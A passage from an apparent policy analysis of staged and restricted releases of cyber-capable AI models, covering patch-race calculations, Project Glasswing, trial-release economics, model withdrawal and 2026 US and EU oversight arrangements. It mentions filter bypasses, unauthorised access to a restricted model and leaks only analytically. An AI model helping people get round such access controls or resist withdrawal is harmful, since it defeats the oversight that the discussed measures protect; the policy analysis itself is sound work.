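| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Window | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
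| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 9 weeks | 33% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 24 weeks | 58% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 9 weeks | 54% |

The top row is Commey's own example, with μ at 0.5, λ_S at 4 and a window of one year. Attackers are so much faster than defenders here that even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. The next two rows use the assumed rates from his main calculation, and the last row doubles the speed of deployment.

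Doubling the speed of patching makes a nine-week window almost as good as a 24-week one, without a longer wait for the public. A provider may therefore do more good by paying for engineers to write and test patches than by extending the window. Commey recommends tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, which would also let the provider see whether defenders were using the time.

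The formula leaves out leaks from the selected group, but these can easily be added as another route to the capability. If the restricted model reached attackers about once a year on average, λ_S would rise from 0.95 to 1.95, and the chance of success for the 24-week window would fall from 58% to 49%.

Deployment also has several stages, and the slowest can hold up the rest. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding and patching flaws as separate bottlenecks. If attackers' activity outgrows either one, the expected number of exploits grows without limit. Giving defenders a model that excels at finding flaws may therefore achieve little, because they still have to patch them.

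### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began the largest trial of this idea on 7 April 2026. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

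Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had the clearest success. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes its announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had included 22 such fixes from work with Opus 4.6. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the team had been working around the clock with AI models since February. Mozilla is also an unusually favourable case because it controls its own code and browsers normally update themselves. This shortens the two slowest steps for defenders, which are fixing the code and getting the fixes to users.

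Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

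Those 75 were 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported and about 2% of the nearly 3,900 it expected its scans to yield. If each flaw would cause equal harm, both figures are well below the 28% that the provider in the worked example needed. The count was made early, with most of the usual 90 days remaining, and it may have missed patches that maintainers published quietly. It also left out repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own software. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average is too low if it covers only finished patches.

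The update also shows that companies can fix vulnerabilities much faster when they own the code. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This fits the argument in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), which shifts attention from finding flaws to the number defenders can fix.

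Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* was much more critical. It complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release details. It also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could have published each partner's patch count without helping attackers. If Schneier is right about other models, early access gave defenders a smaller advantage than Anthropic supposed. The repairs would also have been more urgent, because attackers could already have found the same flaws.

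Glasswing's members had a Mythos-class model to themselves for nine weeks, until Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. This is well short of the 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' calculation, but the defenders' advantage lasted longer than nine weeks because Fable 5's filters kept most of its cyber abilities from the public. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close less than three months later.

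A small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic, and that the group still had access about two weeks later but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The incident seems to have done little harm, but people with worse intentions might have been quieter about their access. It also shows that defenders can lose their head start even if no attacker builds a comparable model.

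### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google used a similar approach on 30 September, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon and offered it first to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google DeepMind's page for the access scheme, *Fairwind Program*, promises trusted partners "a critical head start" and lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as priorities. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. According to Arab News, Google said that other advanced models had missed it. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* says that Google restricts access to approved teams and, like OpenAI, forbids partners to resell or share it.

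Google did not announce a date for the public release, but said it would gather feedback from testers first and then start with paying customers. The laboratory Landolt and colleagues describe commits to a date before the race begins. With a fixed date, defenders know how long they have, but the date may arrive before the patches are ready. Google's approach lets it wait for the patches, as Commey recommends, but only if the feedback covers what defenders have repaired as well as how the model performs. Without published milestones, outsiders can't tell whether a delay is protecting anyone.

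### Defenders outside the group

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the unauthorised group had Mythos Preview before CISA, the US government's own cybersecurity agency, did. Glasswing's first group also included few hospitals, water companies or power companies. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, partly to fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 needed access, Glasswing's roughly 200 members would be 0.2% of them.

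The number of members understates how many people they protect, because everyone who installs a patch benefits when a member repairs a flaw. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

People who install patches slowly may be worse off, at least for a while. A hospital running an old version isn't protected by a patch until it updates, but attackers can study the patch as soon as it appears. In Landolt and colleagues' game, attackers rely heavily on published patches when installation is slow. With two flaws, up to 54% of exploits come from studying patches, but none do if users finish installing within about two weeks. An early-access window that produces hundreds of patches at once could therefore give attackers hundreds of clues about how to attack organisations that are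 months behind on updates.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies such organisations, describes an earlier finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that supports the same conclusion. When attackers and defenders have both invested little in finding flaws, more investment by both tends to help attackers, who can use any flaw the defender has missed. Once investment is high, more tends to help defenders, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws. A large software company with Mythos Preview may have reached the level at which more investment helps defenders, but a small hospital probably has not.

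Giving that hospital the model might not help much, because the hospital may have nobody who can use it. A provider or a government could instead use the model to test the hospital's systems and send the hospital the results, which would also reduce the number of people with access. Somebody would still have to install the patches, which can mean taking old medical equipment out of use.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which other organisations can apply to join. Defenders no longer have to wait for an invitation, but an organisation without a security team is unlikely to apply.

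## Limited release as a test, with withdrawal kept possible

A small first release gives defenders time and gives the provider evidence about how dangerous the model is. The provider can watch what people do with the model, then either open it to everyone or take it back. If taking it back is a real possibility, it can be right to start releasing a model that looks too risky on average.

### One model over two periods

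Suppose a new model is safe with probability 0.7 and dangerous with probability 0.3. If everyone has access, a safe model is worth +100 per period and a dangerous one −400. Full release is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 per period on average, so a provider that could not change its decision later would withhold the model.

Now suppose the provider can offer the model to 10% of users in the first period and thereby learn whether it is dangerous. If benefit and harm both shrink to a tenth, the trial loses 5 on average. In the second period, the provider releases the model if it is safe and withdraws it if it is dangerous, which is worth 70 on average.

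| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, no withdrawal | −50 | −50 | −100 |
| Full release, withdrawal if dangerous | −50 | +70 | +20 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth | −5 | +70 | +65 |
| 10% trial that reveals the truth half the time | −5 | +35 | +30 |

The provider also learns the truth from a full release, and being able to withdraw the model makes a full release better than withholding it. But the provider loses 45 more than it would by learning the same thing from a trial.

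Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to companies adopting AI, which can gain by waiting to see how the technology develops before they pay to deploy it. A trial similarly lets a provider learn about its model before making its main decision. A provider that would keep the model running whatever it learned would gain nothing from a trial. The trial also needs a reasonable chance of revealing something. In the last row, where the provider withholds the model if it learns nothing, the trial is better than withholding if its chance of revealing the truth is above about 7%, and better than a full release if that chance is above about 36%.

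Withdrawal also causes greater losses as more people come to depend on the model. If removing it from everyone would cause a loss of 100 in interrupted work, and removing it from the trial users would cause a loss of 10, the value of a full release falls from +20 to −10, while the value of the trial falls only from +65 to +62. If the loss from a full withdrawal were more than 400, a provider would leave the model running even if it knew the model was dangerous, so the right to withdraw it would have no value.

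### Choosing the size of the trial

A larger trial usually teaches more but exposes more people to harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this choice in a two-period model. A developer first sells an AI system to n of N households. The chance of learning about its harms is

(n/n*)^a,

where n* is the number of users that makes learning certain, and a is between 0 and 1. Because a is below 1, the first few users teach the most. Some trial is therefore worth running whenever full release looks too risky, as long as good news could change the decision and the trial has no fixed cost.

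The best trial size is

n = n* × (a × Λ × N/n*)^(1/(1 − a)),

up to a maximum of n*. Λ is the expected gain from an informed decision later divided by the expected loss from releasing now. In the example it is 70/50, or 1.4. If only a full release makes learning certain and a is 0.5, the best trial includes (0.5 × 1.4)², or 49%, of users. It has a 70% chance of revealing the truth and is worth +24.5, compared with about +17 for a 10% trial and +20 for a full release. If 10% of users are enough to make learning certain, the formula gives the original trial, worth +65.

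### Why taxes fail and a two-stage rule works

An unregulated developer releases too much because it bears only part of the harm. The usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this tax works if developers and society agree about the risk, but assume that developers are more optimistic than society.

Suppose the provider in the example earns all the benefit of a full release, 100 a period, and that a dangerous model does 500 of harm. Society puts the chance of danger at 30%, while the provider puts it at 15%. If the provider has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to pay 75 a period and keep 25, so it releases the model to everyone.

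The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the risk. The tax on a full release would then be 150, and the provider would expect to lose 50 in the first period, as society does. But the provider is still more optimistic about the trial's result, so it expects a later gain of 85 instead of 70. It therefore runs a trial on 72% of users, when the best size is 49%.

A higher tax could bring this provider down to testing on 49%. But a provider that shared society's view would test on only 33% under the same tax. The regulator would need a different tax for each provider, based on beliefs it can't observe. If it asked, providers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

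Guerreiro and colleagues propose controlling the number of users directly, in two stages. The regulator first either permits a full release or limits the developer to a trial of the best size. It then uses the trial results to decide whether to permit a full release or require withdrawal. Both providers in the example would want at least 49% of users, so both would run the trial at the full permitted size, and the regulator wouldn't need to know what either of them believed. The rule doesn't rely on payments, so it also works when a developer could not pay for all the harm it caused.

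With more than two periods, the regulator could raise the limit in steps. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports such adaptive quotas when a regulator is still learning and doesn't know what else companies have found out. It recommends changing the limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

The two-stage rule gives the best outcome according to society's estimate of the risk, which could be wrong. If the provider's estimate of 15% were correct, the outcome under the rule would be about 38 worse than under an immediate full release. The regulator also has to know how much a trial of a given size will reveal, which is hard to judge for a new kind of model. The argument for the rule is therefore strongest when there is good reason to think developers are too optimistic, such as their financial interest in a release.

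### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A regulator that wants to learn about a technology might slow its adoption or speed it up, depending on where the information comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slower adoption. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back.

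People in this model learn whether a disaster lies ahead only by waiting. If p is the probability that one does, p falls by λp(1 − p) per year as long as none happens, where 1/λ is the average wait for a disaster if one is coming. In the paper's example, p starts at 20% and the average wait is 20 years, so p is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. The sectors where misuse would do the least damage should adopt first, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

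If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology can justify slower adoption because it does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when so much of the benefit lies in the future.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because it does not require anyone to use the technology. He assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and that the chance of discovering them equals the share of people who have adopted the technology. Under this assumption, learning favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly argued that the only appropriate way to address AI's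 risks is to release products and learn from them.

Under Gans's assumption, a 10% trial would reveal that a model is dangerous only 10% of the time. If nothing went wrong, the probability of danger would fall only from 30% to 28%. That is still too high for a full release, so the provider would have lost 5 with no benefit. A trial would have to include 42% of users before a result without incident could justify a full release, and 71% before it broke even. The best choice is then to release the model to everyone at once and withdraw it if it proves dangerous, which is worth +20.

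In this version of the example, withholding the model would be best if the provider could not withdraw it from people who already had it. More generally, Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious, because a slower start leaves fewer people with a harmful technology. A slight pessimist may still want a limited start, because good news could justify a wider release.

Irreversibility matters much less if a small trial is informative. With the original 10% trial, a provider that could never withdraw access from the trial users would lose another 12 on average, but the trial would still be worth +53. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case in which only the first period counts, so there is no reason to run a trial. This seems too strict when the provider can still stop the model from reaching everyone else.

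Hosted AI models fit neither account exactly. Before release, specialists can measure how well a model writes exploits. But without real users, the provider will find it much harder to learn how many criminals will try to misuse the model and how they will get around its filters. Waiting is also less useful than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because rivals can publish a comparable AI model within months. The provider should therefore test as much as it can before release and use a trial to answer the remaining questions.

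### What a trial can miss

A small trial may include none of the people who would misuse the model. If a million people want access and ten of them are attackers, a random 10% of them would include one attacker on average and have a 35% chance of including none. A trial among vetted users probably includes none. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as an example of the kind of trial they describe, but its members could show Anthropic much more about what the model did for defenders than about how criminals would attack its safeguards.

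The provider would learn more from a more varied group, but the trial would also be more dangerous. The example assumed that a tenth of the users would do a tenth of the damage. If a single skilled attacker in the trial could do half the full damage, the trial would be worth only +17, slightly less than a full release. It is safer to combine vetted users with close monitoring and professional testers who pose as attackers, though the testers may not think of everything that real attackers would.

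The provider's choice of testers can also bias the results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets early access. This would bring in a wider range of uses, and testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

Providers can also limit what people can do with the model instead of how many can use it. The forum post *Staged release* suggests launching without fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, or without software that lets it act more independently. Its author thinks a staged release matters most for companies that are bad at assessing risks before release or preventing misuse afterwards, and adds little for a company that does everything else well.

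Some dangers appear only after a trial is over. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out that users may build tools that make a model more capable, and that new methods of misuse take time to develop. They imagine a company that raises its limit on requests per hour after a long period of safe use. Customers can then run agents that the old limit had kept interrupting, and some use them for a political destabilisation campaign. A good trial result is therefore no reason to give up the ability to withdraw the model.

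A trial can also become a permanent release by accident. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. In the two-period example, a leak at the end of the trial would make the model public whether or not it was dangerous. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a leak would lower the value of the trial by 12, and withholding the model would be better if that chance were above 54%.

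### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early test of this approach. The company built the text generator in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation or automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published them from smallest to largest.

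| Month in 2019 | Model published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters |
| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

After OpenAI published a version of GPT-2, it could still delay the next version but could not withdraw the published one. Delaying the larger versions gave OpenAI time to watch how people used the smaller ones. It also let researchers at four institutions study the risks, including whether GPT-2's text fooled readers and how extremists might use the model.

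OpenAI monitored public forums and found some discussion of misuse but little action. Most of those discussing it seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the first release had prompted much of the talk. They acknowledged that state-backed groups were much harder to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Seeing little misuse in nine months was therefore reasonable evidence about amateurs, but weaker evidence about the people best able to misuse the model.

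Delaying GPT-2's release also became less useful as others caught up. Students at two universities reproduced the model independently, and one group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Each stage of the release tested a weaker model than the next. This works if harm grows steadily with size, but it could miss an ability that appears only in the largest version.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

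A provider can withdraw a hosted model in hours, but it may be reluctant to. According to O'Brien and colleagues, withdrawal can damage the provider's reputation, reduce its revenue, prompt legal claims and drive customers to a less cautious rival. They recommend preparing a range of "deployment corrections", from banning particular users to shutting the model down. A narrow correction is easier to make early because it disrupts fewer people.

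They also argue that withdrawal gets harder as dependence grows. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. But a model's age is only a rough guide to how much people depend on it. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, and the loss still disrupted businesses and governments in several countries.

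The most useful preparation is probably to agree before launch on a fallback for customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. In the two-period example, a full release was worth −10 if withdrawing the model from everyone caused a loss of 100. A fallback that halved this loss would raise the release's value to +5.

A provider can also keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. This helps only if attackers can't use those customers' accounts. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company shuts out its approved customers too, because it fears that attackers will hack them to reach the model.

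Contracts need to allow for withdrawal as well. A guarantee of uptime could push a provider to restore a dangerous model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions for emergencies. They also propose that AI companies pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do with some large losses. The pool would need rules to stop companies from taking more risks just because others would share the cost.

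Someone must also have the authority to act. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a correction and who can order one, including at night when senior managers are asleep. Such authority is often missing in practice. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority or the technical means was missing. For AI agents, it was mostly the technical means.

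Customers can make a new model's withdrawal less disruptive by testing the model on a small part of their work and keeping their old system running. This also makes sense while models are improving quickly, since a customer that commits early may have to pay again to switch. But a provider that wants people to rely on its newest model has little reason to encourage this approach.

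## Access regulated with or by governments

A well-prepared provider can withdraw a model within hours but may not know when to do so. Governments have information and legal powers that companies lack, and in 2026 the US government began to use them on individual models.

### What a government can add

A spy agency may know that a criminal group plans to use a model, or that someone is selling a bypass. With this information, a provider can better estimate the basic model's m (the share of malicious users), h (the harm each does) and leak rate e. In the earlier example with unknown harm, the severe case had a probability of 1% and restriction was worth about $70 million on average. A provider that knew which case was true would restrict the model in the mild case and withdraw it in the severe one. This would be worth about $168 million on average, so the information is worth about $98 million.

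The agency may be unable to show its evidence, which leaves the provider with only a warning. If the agency always recognised the severe case and raised false alarms in fewer than 58% of mild cases, following its warnings would still be better than ignoring them. The 58% threshold is so high because the severe case is so extreme and the example ignores the losses from shutting down.

A government can also check a passport against its own records, which can raise the pass rate s and lower the leak rate. With the leaky filter, restriction was worth $44 million when a private identity check passed 80% of honest users and 40% of attackers. It would be worth $96 million with an official check that passed 95% of honest users and 30% of attackers. But a state agency might then learn who uses which model.

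Common rules matter because users refused by one provider can turn to another. If the users in the worked example could choose between two equally good models and only one provider screened them, the eight attackers it stopped would move to the other provider, and total harm would stay at $500 million. If both providers had to screen, attackers could still try both. With two independent attempts, the share of attackers who get through rises from 20% to 36%, and the value of restriction falls from $80 million to $18 million. Providers could prevent this by sharing the names of people they refuse, but an honest person refused by mistake would then lose access to both models. Rivals that agree on such measures on their own also risk breaking antitrust law. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the leading laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection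 to cooperate on security threats.

Finally, a government that approves a user takes some of the blame if that user carries out an attack. This lowers β, the provider's share of the harm. In the earlier example, a provider with a quarter of the benefit and half of the harm had a private risk ratio of 5, so it withdrew a model when restricting it would have been better for society. Halving the provider's share of the harm would lower the ratio to 2.5 and make restriction its best choice. But a smaller share of the harm would also make a careless provider more careless. Officials may be too cautious, since people will blame them for an attack by someone they approved but rarely thank them when an approved hospital repairs a flaw.

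### Four arrangements

Four arrangements that operated in 2026 divided these tasks very differently: a US executive order, a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, an accord signed at the White House, and the EU's AI Act. The AI Act is a 2024 law, but the European Commission could not enforce it against general-purpose models until August 2026.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
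|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The NSA's director classifies models; the company decides on release | Classified tests of cyber ability | Up to 30 days | None in the order | In use, but the detailed framework is secret |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, with officials approving customers | Government tests and meetings | 13 days | No formal route | Ended on 9 July |
| September accord | Each company | Internal checks and an outside auditor | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January | None, since no outside body gives orders | Companies are setting up the controls |
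| EU AI Act | European Commission | Its own evaluation of the model | No fixed deadline | EU courts | Enforcement powers available since 2 August |

### Thirty days under the June order

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the export-control directive to Anthropic. It sets out a voluntary process in which a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access, and the two together choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

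The order's 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release. If those partners then had the model to themselves for nine weeks, as Glasswing's members did, the public would wait about three months. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

Officials and companies disagreed about how long the review should take. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

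The example with unknown harm allows a rough comparison of these review lengths. Suppose its figures cover one year, after which the model is obsolete. A review that identified the severe case would save up to $98 million, but the public gets no benefit from the model during the review. To be worthwhile, a 14-day review needs at least a 3% chance of identifying the severe case, a 30-day review about 6%, and a 90-day review about 23%.

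Officials presented the detailed framework to selected companies in August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a source said that neither condition was clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which attackers can download and use instead of closed ones, although Chinese developers would probably not have submitted their models anyway.

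Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that reviewers keep models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, that the developer's employees have limited access during the review, and that officials from several offices take part. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the process was voluntary but "we of course did it."

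Formally, a developer that disagrees with the NSA can still release its model, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. The order also gives nobody a right enforceable in court. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Even so, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* gives the best reason to agree, which is that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company that expects this has little freedom to decline, and because the criteria are secret, it would also struggle to show that officials had misapplied them.

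The order is also meant to help defenders whom early-access programmes leave out. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The clearinghouse could speed up patching, which was slow enough to limit Project Glasswing, if it pays for people to write and install patches as well as find flaws.

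### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

The framework did not exist when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

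OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies on 26 June and did not name them. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July.

The participants give different accounts of how customers were chosen. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The Information quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In Axios's *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the preview, a White House official then said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

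The official was disputing reports that the government had cleared the public launch, and was right that no law required clearance, but this does not settle who chose the first 20 customers. Altman's memo is probably the best evidence on that question, because he used it to tell employees how the preview would work. OpenAI also had good reason to agree to the request, because it came less than two weeks after Anthropic had to shut down its models.

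The preview's benefit is harder to judge. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman did not say what the changes were. The 13 days were well worth it if the changes closed a serious bypass, but if the changes were minor, the preview mostly delayed honest users.

### The accord and the EU's powers

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of control:

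- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest

The accord gives no outsider power over who may use a company's models. Each company mainly polices itself, with an auditor it hires, although *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump described the companies as "policing each other". An auditor could measure a filter's leak rate more credibly than the provider can. But PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that companies do not have to publish the results, so customers and rivals may learn nothing from them.

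The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The task force may go further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own members. It could stop members from undercutting each other, but could not stop a developer that refused to join from undercutting them.

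The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

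For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as taking a product back or disabling its use. Anthropic's shutdown in June would therefore have been closer to a recall. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. This process is likely to be slower than the letter Anthropic received, but the provider gets a chance to fix the problem first, and EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. Because the Act concerns the EU market, a provider could comply by blocking a region, without needing to know anyone's nationality.

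The Commission can judge a model well only if it can test the model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, nearly eight weeks after the first defenders received the model. Future access could depend partly on the US government, since Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners.

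### Three bills before Congress

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise the administration's current approach. Under a rule like this, an understaffed regulator delays every release, whereas if the regulator only has the power to block, releases go ahead unless it acts.

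Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Many AI models that would be too dangerous for open access in the basic model would not meet this very high threshold, so most decisions about restriction would stay with providers.

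The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could stop a model without having most of the means to evaluate it, which was also the problem in June.

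None of these blocking powers would determine which customers may use a model that the government allows. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would support withdrawing access rather than selecting who gets it. It would require developers to maintain ways to shut down advanced systems, which could include cutting off users' access.

### Organisations, individuals and nationalities

A rule on access can approve organisations, individuals or nationalities, and each requires the provider to know something different.

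| Basis of approval | Example | What the provider must know |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | GPT-5.6 preview; first return of Mythos 5 | Which organisation holds the account |
| Headquarters | US chip rule of November 2026 | Where the customer and its ultimate parent company are based |
| Individual | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Who each person is, and that the same person is using the account |
| Nationality | The June directive to Anthropic | The citizenship and residency status of every user, including those behind a customer's software |

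Approving organisations is the quickest method because a provider already knows who pays for most business accounts. The first return of Mythos 5 used the same method and began on the day OpenAI announced its preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. But this method relies on each employer to control its staff. If 20 approved firms each gave the model to 10,000 employees, and those employees were as likely to be attackers as the users in the worked example, the chance that at least one attacker had access would be about 86%. Employees of vetted firms are probably less risky than the public, and their employers can watch them, but the provider has not vetted each employee.

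A rule based on headquarters requires more research into the customer but still avoids checking each employee. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new controls on chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose parent company is based there. A provider can look up a customer's owners before signing a contract, but it would find it much harder to ask for the residency status of everyone who might use the service.

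Of these methods, only individual approval can give an independent researcher access on their own merits. It is also the most expensive for the provider, and it leaves the person's intent uncertain. Checking nationality takes almost as much work and gives much weaker evidence of danger. A government worried about a foreign intelligence service would learn more from a user's employer and past conduct than from a passport alone.

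### Who should choose the users

Altman accepts government testing as long as it is "understandable, fair and quick", but he objects to the government picking customers. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad who need them. The GPT-5.6 review was quick, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair because the process was secret.

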